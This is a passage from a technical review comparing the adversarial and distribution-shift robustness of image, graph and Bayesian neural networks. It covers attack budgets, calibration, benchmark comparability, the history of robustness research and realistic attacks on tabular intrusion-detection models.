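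EmpCov improved accuracy on most corruptions, and in several tests made HMC competitive with deep ensembles. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. It hardly helped the network with fog or brightness changes, which shift the average pixel value. Brightening every pixel by c shifts a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore tried a second prior, SumFilter, that favours filters whose weights add up to about zero. With this prior, the network matched or beat MAP on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and an edge-drawing effect. But SumFilter did not improve on the standard prior under Gaussian noise.

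Neither prior addresses misleading patterns that do vary during training. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit in the training images but not in the test images. A convolutional network was 48.6% accurate with MAP, 64.3% with HMC and 73.0% as a deep ensemble. EmpCov barely changed the HMC result (64.4%), because the ten pixels varied strongly in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them. The test also shows that HMC can be more robust than MAP under a different kind of shift.

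If this explanation is right, Bayesian networks should also do poorly with very small training sets, because a few images leave many directions untested. With 50 MNIST digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and MAP 66.4%. With 1,000, both were about 90% accurate.

### Later evidence

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, also change the prior, but make it depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data. To imitate shift without new data, they draw many small random samples from the training set, and these samples differ from one another by chance. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. EmpCov instead aims to stop irrelevant changes from affecting the prediction.

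Bayesian averaging has shown no general advantage under distribution shift. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compares nine methods on sleep recordings and describes the question of whether it helps as unsettled. It cites evidence that including more of the posterior around each member of a deep ensemble can improve results on shifted data but worsen them on familiar data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) leaves out BNNs, covering only popular methods that fit into standard training and work with any architecture.

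Most methods seem to fail under severe shift. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), models predicted intervals that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. On familiar data from seven engineering datasets, Bayesian networks and ensembles came close to that share. The intervals contained the true value less often under mild shift, and far less often under severe shift. Every method that had to answer for every input fell short of the stated share. These were regression tasks, so the results are weak evidence about image classifiers, but the pattern matches the one Ovadia and colleagues found.

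A BNN that detects natural distribution shift well may still fail against an attacker, since Feng and colleagues were able to make BNNs reject in-distribution images and accept out-of-distribution ones.

### How homophily changes confidence

Image classifiers tend to be overconfident, but *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) reports that graph networks are often underconfident on familiar data. The paper derives a formula for how distribution shift changes calibration in a linear graph network with two classes that was calibrated on its training graph. When the network's confidence is σ(t), its accuracy on the new graph is σ(κt), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts a score into a probability and κ depends on homophily and on how informative the features are.

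The earlier example of nodes with four neighbours shows the effect. When three of the four share the node's class, the correct score t is 6 times the averaged feature. When only two do, it is 2 times the averaged feature, so κ is 2/6. The table follows a network trained on the first kind of graph:

| Neighbours in the node's own class, new graph | κ | Accuracy when the network is 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
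| 4 of 4 | 1.67 | 97% |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.33 | 68% |
| 1 of 4 | −0.33 | 32% |

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/κ, which is 3 in the third row, restores calibration. No positive temperature can restore calibration in the last row, because most of the predictions are wrong and temperature scaling never changes the predictions.

A single temperature for the whole graph is enough if the shift affects all nodes alike. When Bahi chose this temperature using the new graph's labels, it restored calibration on all five real graphs he tried. Without those labels, his method has to estimate the network's accuracy on the new graph. This version halved the calibration error on synthetic shifts but was unreliable on the real graphs.

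Averaging over weights would probably not solve this problem. The sampled networks are all trained on the same graph, in which neighbours usually share a class, so they should make similar predictions even where neighbours no longer usually do. However, Bahi reports that G-ΔUQ, which estimates model uncertainty from a single specially trained graph network, was consistently better calibrated on shifted graphs than Monte Carlo dropout or temperature scaling.

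### Random weights, edges or labels

Graph models that represent uncertainty differ in what they treat as random. The simplest reuse a method from image models, such as dropout or a distribution over a GCN's weights. Others make the edges random, either by dropping some or by giving each a probability. The Bayesian GCN of Zhang, Pal and colleagues combines random graphs with random weights. A variational version fits a distribution over graphs by optimisation, much as variational inference for image models fits one over weights.

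*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier work for mostly measuring performance on the main task, such as accuracy, rather than the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Some researchers used uncertainty only to build a more robust classifier, as in RGCN, the defence with random node features that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked adaptively. An adaptive attack on a model with random edges would need more care. As with a BNN, the attacker should target the averaged prediction, in this case an average over many sampled graphs. If the model infers its graph from the data, the attacker also has to account for how each flip changes that inference.

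### Graph Posterior Network

Stadler and colleagues' own model, Graph Posterior Network (GPN), has fixed weights and fixed edges. The random quantity is each node's set of class probabilities. GPN collects evidence for each class in the form of pseudo-counts, which work like a number of observed examples:

1. A small network converts each node's own features into a short row of numbers, without using any links.
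2. For each class, a learned density measures how typical that row is of the class. A typical row gets a high pseudo-count, and a row unlike anything in training gets almost none.
3. GPN averages the pseudo-counts over the surrounding nodes, weighted by personalised PageRank.
4. It adds a prior count of 1 to each class. The totals define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities.

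Suppose a biology paper's features have been scrambled, so its own pseudo-counts are zero. PageRank gives the paper itself a weight of 0.4 and each of its two neighbours 0.3. The neighbours have pseudo-counts of 20 and 10 for biology and none for physics, the only other class. The weighted sums are 9 for biology and 0 for physics. Adding 1 to each gives totals of 10 and 1, so GPN predicts biology with a probability of 91%. If the paper had no neighbours, the totals would be 1 and 1, and the probability would be 50%. Totals of 50 and 50 would also give 50%, but they would indicate conflicting evidence instead of missing evidence.

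Stadler and colleagues tested GPN by replacing node features with random numbers. On Cora-ML, with features drawn from a normal distribution, GPN still classified 81.5% of the altered nodes correctly, compared with 18.3% for a GCN with dropout and 21.0% for an ensemble of ten GCNs. GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5% when this noise was applied to 80% of all nodes, while the other models lost more than half of their accuracy when only 20% of nodes were noisy. The other models' predictions also became more certain as their accuracy fell.

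These conditions favour GPN. Word features are 0 or 1, so normally distributed values are unlike anything in the training data, and GPN's pseudo-counts identified the altered nodes perfectly. With a milder change that gave each word a 50% chance of being present, GPN's lead in accuracy over the ensemble shrank to three percentage points (81.0% against 78.0%). Even this change is easy to detect, because an altered document contains about half of the vocabulary. Stadler and colleagues proved that GPN's evidence vanishes for extreme features, but they give no guarantee for inputs close to the training data.

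A more natural test left some classes out of the training labels and measured how well uncertainty identified the nodes in those classes. On Cora-ML, where random guessing scores 50, GPN scored 86.3 and the best of the other models scored about 83. On a graph of 169,343 papers, GPN scored 74.8 and the next best model scored 72.4.

Changed edges are a harder problem for GPN, which assumes homophily. When Stadler and colleagues changed edges at random, the predictions became less decisive because neighbours conflicted more often, but the average amount of evidence stayed constant. An attacker who chose the edges could make GPN both wrong and more certain. In the example, suppose new links to three physics papers, each with a pseudo-count of 20, take 0.6 of the PageRank weight and leave each original neighbour with 0.1. The totals become 4 for biology and 13 for physics, so GPN predicts physics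 with a probability of 76%, and its total evidence rises from 11 to 17. Random rewiring rarely produces this pattern, so the edge tests do not measure how GPN would perform under an adaptive attack.

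## Which comparisons between the families are sound

An undefended GCN was still 64.1% accurate on Cora-ML after an attacker had changed up to a tenth of the edges. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 44.04% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. These figures don't show that an undefended graph network is more robust than a defended image network, because the two tests differ in almost every respect:

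| | CNNs | GNNs | BNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of prediction | One image | Usually one node of a shared graph | Usually one image, averaged over sampled networks |
| Usual budget | 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | A share of all edges, or a number of edges per target | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST |
| Standard attack | AutoAttack | No single one, but often Nettack, Metattack, PGD or PR-BCD | No single one, but often FGSM or PGD |
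| Typical test data | CIFAR-10 (10,000 test images), ImageNet (50,000 validation images) | Cora (2,708 nodes), PubMed (19,717 nodes) | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 (10,000 test images each) |
| Shared leaderboard | RobustBench | Graph Robustness Benchmark, with narrower coverage | RobustBench excludes networks with random output |
| Independence of test cases | Each image has its own attack and budget | In whole-graph attacks, all nodes share one altered graph | Each image has its own attack and budget |

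The Graph Robustness Benchmark is a weaker standard than RobustBench. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that it uses only transfer attacks. Ngo and colleagues add that it mainly covers evasion attacks on whole graphs and leaves out poisoning, attacks on single nodes and the distinction between homophilic and heterophilic graphs.

Two scores from the graph column may not be comparable either. Nettack left 1% of its targets correctly classified on Cora-ML when the budget was each target's degree plus two. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, Nettack left about two thirds of its targets on Cora correctly classified when the budget was one edge.

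### Converting one budget into another

On Cora, a limit of 5% of the edges allows 263 flips among 3.67 million pairs of nodes. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of an image. Which budget is larger depends on the measure:

| Measure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Cora, 5% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries that may change | 100% | 0.007% |
| Largest change to one entry, as a share of its range | 3.1% | 100% |
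| L2 distance | 1.7 | 16.2 |
| Examples that share the budget | 1 | Up to 2,708 |

The image attacker can change about 14,000 times as large a share of the entries as the graph attacker, but the graph attacker can move the input about nine times as far in L2 distance. Neither measure captures whether a change alters the correct label. A change of 8/255 leaves the object in a picture recognisable, but Gosch and colleagues showed on synthetic graphs that common edge budgets can change a node's correct label. Some predictions counted as errors in a graph network's score may therefore be correct.

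Graph and image classifiers also differ in how accurate they can be without the attacked data. A CIFAR-10 classifier can only guess without the image, and is right 10% of the time, but a Cora classifier can still use the words of each document without the edges. If those words alone allow 60% accuracy, a graph network that is 60% accurate under attack gains nothing from the graph, while 60% under attack on CIFAR-10 would be a good result.

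### Test cases that share a graph

An attack on 10,000 images is 10,000 separate trials, so a robust accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. An attack on the whole Cora graph produces a single altered graph. With 80% of the nodes in the test set, the same formula gives a standard error of about one percentage point, but it assumes that the 2,166 predictions are independent. The predictions share edges, model weights and an attack budget, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on five random splits of each graph.

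Attacks on single nodes alter the graph separately for each target, but researchers usually test few targets. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested 120 per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, and Ngo and colleagues tested 50 per run. Against GNNGuard on Cora, the seven evasion attacks in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark had average success rates between 6.3% and 8.4%, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 5.0 points, so the differences are too small to rank the attacks.

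Single-node and whole-graph scores also reflect different weaknesses. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of flips needed to change one node's prediction was usually proportional to that node's degree, but that whole-graph attacks tended to change predictions about equally for nodes of all degrees.

### Bayesian networks and their ordinary twins

A comparison is much easier to interpret when the data and the attack budget stay the same and only the model changes. A BNN is best compared with an ordinary network of the same architecture, trained on the same images. The attacker must compute a separate attack on each network and target the BNN's averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues' tests met these conditions, and the BNNs had no meaningful advantage.

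Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 comparison by Blaas as the first negative evidence. Blaas compared a network sampled with HMC with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and observed no difference in robustness. Feng and colleagues cite another 2021 study, by Uchendu and colleagues, which claimed marginal improvements when two larger image architectures used variational inference.

If a BNN beat its non-Bayesian twin, the gain might come from averaging several networks rather than from Bayesian inference. A BNN that averages ten sampled networks uses ten sets of weights, while its twin uses one. Comparing the BNN with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks would show how much of the gain came from averaging alone. This control matters because such ensembles did best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted images.

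### Graph networks and networks without a graph

A GNN can usefully be compared with the MLP from Mujkanovic and colleagues' RAUC measure. If an attack lowers the GNN's accuracy below the MLP's, using the attacked graph is worse than using no graph. The comparison can also help a user choose between the two networks. Suppose a GNN is 84% accurate on a clean graph and 48% accurate on an attacked one, while the MLP is 60% accurate on both. If the probability of an attack is p, the GNN's expected accuracy is 84 − 36p, which is higher than the MLP's when p is below two thirds. The GNN is therefore the better choice for a user who expects attacks only occasionally, while the MLP is better for one who cares about the worst case. This reasoning applies only to edge attacks, because an attacker who changes features can harm both networks.

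### Graph networks and CNNs on the same pictures

A GNN and a CNN can also do the same task, image classification. *Vision GNN* (2022) introduced ViG, a network that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a node. The usual version cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch has links from the patches with the most similar features, wherever they are in the image. ViG rebuilds these links at every layer, whereas most GNNs use a fixed graph (*GraphLeap*, 2026).

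The attacker changes pixels, within the same budget as for a CNN, and the edges change only as a consequence. This makes the comparison fair but may weaken gradient attacks. Suppose a patch links to its nine most similar patches, and the ninth and tenth have similarities of 0.71 and 0.70. A tiny change to the pixels can swap them. The gradient is computed with the current links fixed, so it gives PGD no information about the effect of the swap. A sound test should therefore include an attack without gradients, such as Square Attack, or replace the choice of neighbours with a smooth approximation during the attack, as Foth and colleagues did for parts of graph transformers.

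Results for ViG itself are less direct. *Explaining Vision GNNs* (Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) found that a small ViG's accuracy fell from 68.6% on 10,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures to 2.7% on the 7,500 pictures of ImageNet-A. The paper calls the ImageNet-A pictures adversarial, but nobody altered them, so the result reflects distribution shift, not resistance to a computed attack. The paper also did not test a CNN alongside ViG. A ResNet-101 also scored 2.7% on ImageNet-A in Radford and colleagues' tests, which suggests that using a graph did not remove the weaknesses of ordinary ImageNet models, although the two evaluations were separate.

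Chaidos and colleagues also measured how well the links separated the main object from the background. In the earliest layers, the score was 0.236 for ordinary pictures and 0.095 for ImageNet-A. They interpret this to mean that the model struggles with difficult images. However, linked patches were about equally similar and equally far apart in both sets, and the score also depends on how much of the picture the object fills. Smaller objects in ImageNet-A could explain some of the difference.

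Nikolentzos, Thomas and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Image Classification using Graph-based Representations and Graph Neural Networks*. They turned each MNIST digit into a graph with one node per pixel, linked to its eight surrounding pixels. On clean digits, a CNN with two convolutional layers was 99.1% accurate and a plain GNN 96.4%. A hybrid, which passed the output of graph layers to a CNN, reached 99.4%.

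They then attacked 10,000 test digits with FGSM, at budgets up to 0.3. The hybrid kept the most accuracy and the CNN came second. At 0.3, the CNN and the plain GNN both had error rates above 87%, close to the 90% expected from guessing, so the graph by itself evidently gave no protection. The hybrid's advantage is less certain, because a lead under FGSM can nearly disappear under PGD, as it did for BNNs on CIFAR-10.

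Nikolentzos and colleagues also scaled, rotated and shifted the digits. The hybrid again did best, except when digits moved by more than seven pixels. The plain GNN did far worse than the other networks on shifted digits, which is surprising because it had no information about where each pixel was. Large shifts can push part of a digit out of the frame, so this test did not measure sensitivity to position alone.

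Other researchers have added graph components to existing image models. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) describes a branch that links SIFT keypoints, which are distinctive spots, such as corners, that a hand-designed algorithm finds. Adding this branch to a vision transformer raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 4.1% to 41.06% and lowered its clean accuracy from 97.88% to 96.79%. But the attack budget was only 0.0056, or about 1.4 levels out of 255, which is less than a fifth of the usual limit. Finding keypoints also involves steps without useful gradients, so an attack that follows only the transformer's gradients would overstate the benefit.

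*Robust Airport Surface Object Detection Based on Graph Neural Network* reports that a detector derived from ViG was more precise and more robust than the original model. But the new detector has a different architecture and was also trained adversarially, and that training could account for the added robustness.

Comparisons between CNNs and vision transformers show how easily such rankings change, even on the same images. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), transformers trained only on standard ImageNet appeared more robust than ResNets of equivalent size, particularly under PGD. When the models were pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, ResNets did better under FGSM and transformers under PGD. The paper also found that larger pre-training sets improved robustness to attack, while *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021)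 found no improvement without adversarial training.

Images altered to fool a transformer often failed to fool a ResNet, and vice versa. If the same is true of ViG, testing it on images altered to fool a CNN would make it look more robust than it is, just as Pang and colleagues' transferred images did for BNNs.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found CNNs the least robust in most of its tests, and suggests that applying the same filters across the whole image may be one reason. In a small experiment with one training image per class, the changes that fooled a CNN formed stripes across the whole image, while those that fooled a fully connected network formed a single central stripe. GNNs similarly apply the same weights at every node, so this argument gives no reason to expect them to be more robust than CNNs.

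### Whether robustness costs accuracy

On images, training a network to resist attacks usually reduces its clean accuracy, as Bunzel's comparison showed. Architecture can also cause this trade-off. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports that adding blocks to help a transformer learn low-level features raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust.

Robustness to corruption follows a different pattern. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* describes three methods and architectures that improved it without losing accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* compared CNNs, transformers and MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches with fully connected layers, and found that models with higher clean accuracy also tended to do better on ImageNet-C.

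A weak attack can make the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness seem to disappear. *AGC* (2026) compares defences for a version of CLIP with a ResNet, averaged over eight datasets. TeCoA, which trains CLIP further on attacked images, lowered clean accuracy from 53.2% to 37.1% and raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 0.4% to 37.0%. R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompts while classifying, reached 45.2% under PGD, apparently without losing clean accuracy (53.7%). But on one dataset, TeCoA was slightly more accurate under attack than on clean images (16.6% against 16.5%). An effective attack on that network should not raise its accuracy, so R-TPT's result needs to be confirmed with an attack designed for R-TPT.

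For edge changes, Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On Cora-ML, the networks with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher RAUC. They caution that more powerful defences might still reveal a trade-off on graphs.

The measure itself produces part of this relation. Suppose an MLP is 60% accurate, and two graph networks each lose three points of accuracy for every 1% of edges changed. The first starts at 84% and falls to the MLP's accuracy at a budget of 8%, so the area between its accuracy line and the MLP's is 96. The second starts at 81% and falls to the MLP's accuracy at 7%, for an area of 73.5. The second network's RAUC is 23% lower, although both lose accuracy at the same rate. Mujkanovic and colleagues intended the measure to penalise lost clean accuracy, but that penalty makes it less suitable for detecting a trade-off.

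Their choice of models also made a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness less likely to appear. They tuned the models to keep clean accuracy constant, which rules out settings that gain robustness by lowering it, and they left out adversarial training, the method best documented to reduce clean accuracy on images.

Comparing different models can hide a trade-off on images too. On RobustBench, the leader beats Madry and colleagues' network on both clean and robust accuracy, and that network beats k-Winners-Take-All on both. Judging by these three, accuracy and robustness rise together. The cost becomes visible only when the architecture stays the same and the training changes:

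| Network and data | Change in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary to defended | 94.78% to 92.16% | 0.0% to 67.73% |
| GPRGNN, Citeseer | Ordinary to adversarial, with PR-BCD | 74.2% to 72.6% | 45.9% to 64.3% |
| Adv-BNN, STL-10 | Weaker to stronger training attack | 59.9% to 53.2% | 8.6% to 13.4% |

The figures come from RobustBench, Gosch and colleagues, and Zimmermann, in that order. Clean accuracy fell in all three families, but the sizes of the drops are not comparable because the budgets and data differ.

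However, robust training on graphs does not always lower clean accuracy much. On Citeseer, adversarial training with LR-BCD lowered a GCN's clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, and Zügner and Günnemann's robust training against feature changes caused no loss. Both GCNs learned from few labels, so training that discouraged reliance on small details may also have reduced overfitting. Repeating these tests with many more labels would show whether this is why accuracy fell so little.

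Weak defences probably explain much of Mujkanovic and colleagues' result, since a defence that adds no robustness can't show what robustness costs.

The data also limit how much clean accuracy a graph network must lose to resist edge attacks. It can always resist them completely by ignoring the edges, an option with no equivalent for a CNN under a pixel attack. In Gosch and colleagues' synthetic graphs, ignoring the edges lowers the best possible classifier's clean accuracy by 0.5 points when features nearly identify the class (K = 5), but by 23 points when they are less informative (K = 1). Ignoring informative edges would also make the network over-robust. If over-robustness counts as an error, Gosch and colleagues' proof implies that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, at least for a single new node.

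## Why most robustness research has been about images

Many of the methods that researchers use on graphs and Bayesian networks, including PGD and adversarial training, came from work on images, which produced far more papers. For a review, Tocchetti and colleagues searched four databases for work published since 2012. They found that, as of mid-2022, papers on computer vision, especially convolutional networks, greatly outnumbered those from other areas such as language processing, for both attacks and defences.

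Their selection of papers may have exaggerated the imbalance. Their search returned about 100,000 results, or 35,800 after they removed duplicates and older papers. They then read the abstracts and kept 1,800, leaving out papers that required expertise in a particular field, such as healthcare. Finally, they dropped papers whose subject tags appeared only once, such as "audio signal", which left 560. They summarised 380 of these.

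Dropping rare tags favours large fields. Suppose 20 papers on image classifiers share one tag, while ten papers on ten kinds of sensor data each have a different tag. The image papers outnumber the others two to one before the rare tags are dropped, and afterwards only the image papers remain. Every search also required the word "robust" or "robustness", so it could miss a paper on evading spam filters that used neither. But these choices probably don't explain the gap between images and language, since language processing is neither a rare tag nor a narrow specialism.

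### Attacks and natural changes

Within image research, attacks received more attention than natural changes such as fog or sensor noise. For *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) searched for studies of natural changes published between January 2012 and July 2021. None of their search terms mentioned attacks, yet nearly half of the papers they excluded were only about attacks.

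Only 53 studies remained, of which 38 dealt with image classification, four with object detection and two with segmentation (marking the outline of each object). Much of what researchers know about robustness on images therefore comes from one task. Progress was also modest. In 11 studies, noise still lowered accuracy by more than 20%, even with the proposed improvement.

Drenkow and colleagues found hardly any formal definitions of robustness to natural changes, whereas researchers studying attacks had a precise one, based on a limit on how much the pixels could change. A precise definition makes it easier to state results and improve on other people's, which may be one reason attacks attracted more work.

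### The turn to language models

Research on attacks has grown quickly. Carlini's (2018) list of papers on adversarial examples had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025. Waseda University has continued the list, using a classifier trained on the old entries to select new papers. By 1 September 2026 it had added another 2,806, or about eight a day.

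The continued list isn't sorted by type of data, so it doesn't show how many of these papers are about images. Titles from August 2026 include attacks on face recognition, object detectors, chatbots, software agents and robots, and a defence for graph networks that detect network intrusions. Because the classifier was trained on older papers, it may miss some newer kinds of attack.

Other sources also report that attention has moved towards large language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that research on attacks has shifted to these and other generative models. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) describes the same shift and devotes one of its two parts to models that process both images and language. *LLLMs* (2025), which tracks research on the limitations of language models, found that security risks became a more common topic between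 2022 and 2025.

The largest measured change comes from *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified AI safety papers by topic. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of these papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, a rise the paper links to language models. However, these categories cover more than robustness, and the paper notes that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers.

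Images still dominate some specialised areas. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) catalogued 50 papers, mostly on attacks that use diffusion models. Eighteen concerned image classifiers, ten concerned models that combine images and language, and four used diffusion to attack text or language models. Diffusion models are best known for generating images, so this count is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

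Language models have therefore become the main new subject of attack research, but none of these sources shows that more papers now study them than images.

### Testing the explanations

The early work that Rando and colleagues cite includes a 2004 attack on spam filters, nine years before the first image study they mention. So images must have become the main focus of robustness research for some reason other than being studied first.

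Tocchetti and colleagues suggest, but do not test, several possible reasons why most robustness research has been about images. Pictures have many features that an attacker can change, and researchers have many ways to measure the distance between two pictures. A small change is harder to define for word embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent words inside a language model. "Robustness" may also mean something different in fields such as signal processing.

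One way to test such explanations is to look for other types of data with the same advantages:

| Data | Can an attacker make tiny changes? | Can people judge whether the meaning has changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes | Yes, by looking |
| Audio | Yes | Yes, by listening |
| Tables | In some columns | Often only with expert knowledge |
| Graphs | In continuous features, but not in edges | Rarely |
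| Text | No | Yes, by reading |

Gradient attacks depend on tiny changes to the input. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Rando and colleagues report that automated attacks on image classifiers did better than people at finding the most damaging inputs, while people still do better against language models. This helps explain why image attacks became strong so quickly.

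But audio has the same advantage, and listeners can judge whether a recording still contains the same words. If these two properties were enough to attract researchers, audio should have been about as popular as images. Yet *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) considered audio one of the less-represented types of data, so it included extra searches for audio attacks.

Shared datasets and pretrained models also made image research easier to start. Anyone could download CIFAR-10, attack a published network and compare the result with earlier ones. Standard robustness benchmarks came later. RobustBench appeared in 2020, when the field was already large and Carlini's list had more than 1,000 papers. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tables, cites a time-series benchmark from 2020 and a graph benchmark from 2021, so image benchmarks had little or no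 head start over those two fields.

Datasets can also follow attention instead of causing it. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for language-model safety. Nine dated from 2020 or earlier, 33 from 2021 and 2022, and 102 from later. According to the review, the first period of growth followed the release of the language model GPT-3 in mid-2020, and the later surge coincided with growing public interest. Shared datasets probably attract more researchers once they exist, but that doesn't explain how the interest began.

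Researchers may also have focused on images because attacks on them make striking demonstrations. People immediately understand the problem when a sticker makes a classifier misread a traffic sign. Changing a payment from 100 to 101 euros so that a fraud detector accepts it could do as much harm, but the change isn't visually striking. This explanation is plausible, but none of the reviews tests whether demonstrations influenced what researchers chose to study.

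There is also little evidence that publication incentives explain the focus on images. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, Carlini complained that leading conferences were accepting broken defences at a worrying rate. This could increase the number of papers, since one team can publish a defence and another can publish the attack that breaks it. But the same could happen with any type of data, and Carlini does not compare images with other data, so the incentive may explain why a popular subject keeps growing but not why images became popular.

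Language models are the hardest test for explanations based on convenience. Their input is discrete, and an attacker can usually write any prompt, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded, because someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, whereas an image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. Companies also update many language models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

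Many researchers moved to language models even though text is less convenient to work with than images, so a subject can become popular without convenient data. A simpler explanation is that researchers attack whichever models are most prominent, which were deep image classifiers in the 2010s and are language models now. This fits the timing, although it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Convenience better explains why image research used fixed limits on perturbation size, automated attacks and scores that laboratories could compare.

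### Tables

Hospitals, banks and security teams rely heavily on tabular data, in which each row describes a patient, a payment or a network connection. Robustness researchers have studied this kind of data less than its practical importance would suggest.

In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) carried out what they believe is the first systematic review of attacks on models for tabular data. They found 53 papers, five on a preprint server and the other 48 spread across 45 journals, conferences and workshops. None of the journals specialised in AI or machine learning, although 14 papers appeared at conferences and workshops in those fields.

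The 53 papers are only part of the research on tabular robustness. The review covers only new attacks, and leaves out papers that mainly propose defences or test models with existing attacks. It also leaves out attacks that alter the original object before a program converts it into a row of numbers, such as rewriting a malicious file to evade a malware detector, even if the detector works on a table. Because the main search required the phrase "tabular data", it could miss security papers that never describe their data that way. The earliest attack in the review dates from 2018, long after the work on spam filters.

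The papers in the review appeared in scattered venues, which suggests that researchers were working on separate applications instead of a common problem. The review classed 24 papers as general, 19 as cybersecurity, five as finance and five as other applications. Dyrmishi and colleagues call for more unified benchmarks. They suggest that growing interest in generative AI may partly explain why the number of new papers levelled off after rising until 2021.

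A limit on the size of changes works much less well for tables than for images. All pixel values use the same scale, and a small change to any pixel leaves the picture looking much the same. The columns of a table have different units and meanings. Changing an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one entry, but it may justify a different decision from a bank. Some changes are impossible, such as a new date of birth, and others are possible only in combination. If one column holds total debt and two others hold mortgage and credit card debt, an attacker who changes the mortgage must also change the total.

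Graph researchers similarly struggle to decide which edge changes count as small. With tables, researchers can at least write explicit rules, since a program can check whether an age is a whole number or whether the debts add up. But they must write new rules for every dataset, which makes results harder to compare than on CIFAR-10.

Most of the gradient attacks in the review adapt image attacks. Some add a step that makes each altered row valid again, much as PGD returns pixel values to their allowed range. Others penalise changes to features that are difficult to alter. But many tabular models consist of decision trees, which have no useful gradients. Gradient-free attacks slightly outnumbered gradient-based ones in the review.

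### What happens when tabular attacks must be realistic

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these rules matter. Its tool, AURORA, attacks a tabular model and gives less weight to altered rows that are invalid or too far from the originals.

The test used CatBoost, a decision-tree model that classified network connections as normal or as one of several types of intrusion. Its four features were the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection's state. The model was 99.74% accurate on unaltered data.

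The protocol and the state are categories. The dataset represents each category by a group of columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images that needs only the model's predicted labels, ignores this rule. It put numbers as large as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Silva and colleagues also ran a constrained version that converted the altered values back into valid categories after the attack, and A2PM, an attack that respects the categories throughout. These are the results on 1,000 connections:

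| Attack | Predictions changed | After discounting unrealistic rows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 0.12% | 193 seconds |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 42.9% | 42.9% | 196 seconds |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0.17 seconds |

An evaluator who ran only the original HopSkipJump and counted every changed prediction could conclude that the attack was very effective, even though almost none of its altered rows could exist. Excluding the impossible rows would instead make the model look almost perfectly robust, even though A2PM changed nearly nine in ten predictions using valid rows.

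AURORA's overall score shows the second mistake. On a scale where 100 is the most robust, the model's worst-case score was 73 when Silva and colleagues used only the original attacks, and 13 when they used the constrained attacks and A2PM. The gap would have been wider if the tool had discounted unrealistic rows in all three components of the score. It still counts those rows in full when it measures the loss of accuracy, and that component accounts for nearly all of the 27 points the model lost under the original attacks.

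The test of realism is also fairly lenient. Replacing one category with another counts as a distance of 2, and the tool accepts distances up to about 4, so an attacker can replace both the protocol and the connection state. The constrained HopSkipJump had a typical distance of 4.0, which suggests that it often replaced both. A row with both changes may be valid as data, but the test doesn't show that an intruder could produce such a connection and still carry out the intrusion. One row of the published results also looks wrong, because discounting should never raise a success rate, yet in that row the rate rose from 9.4% to 10.2%.

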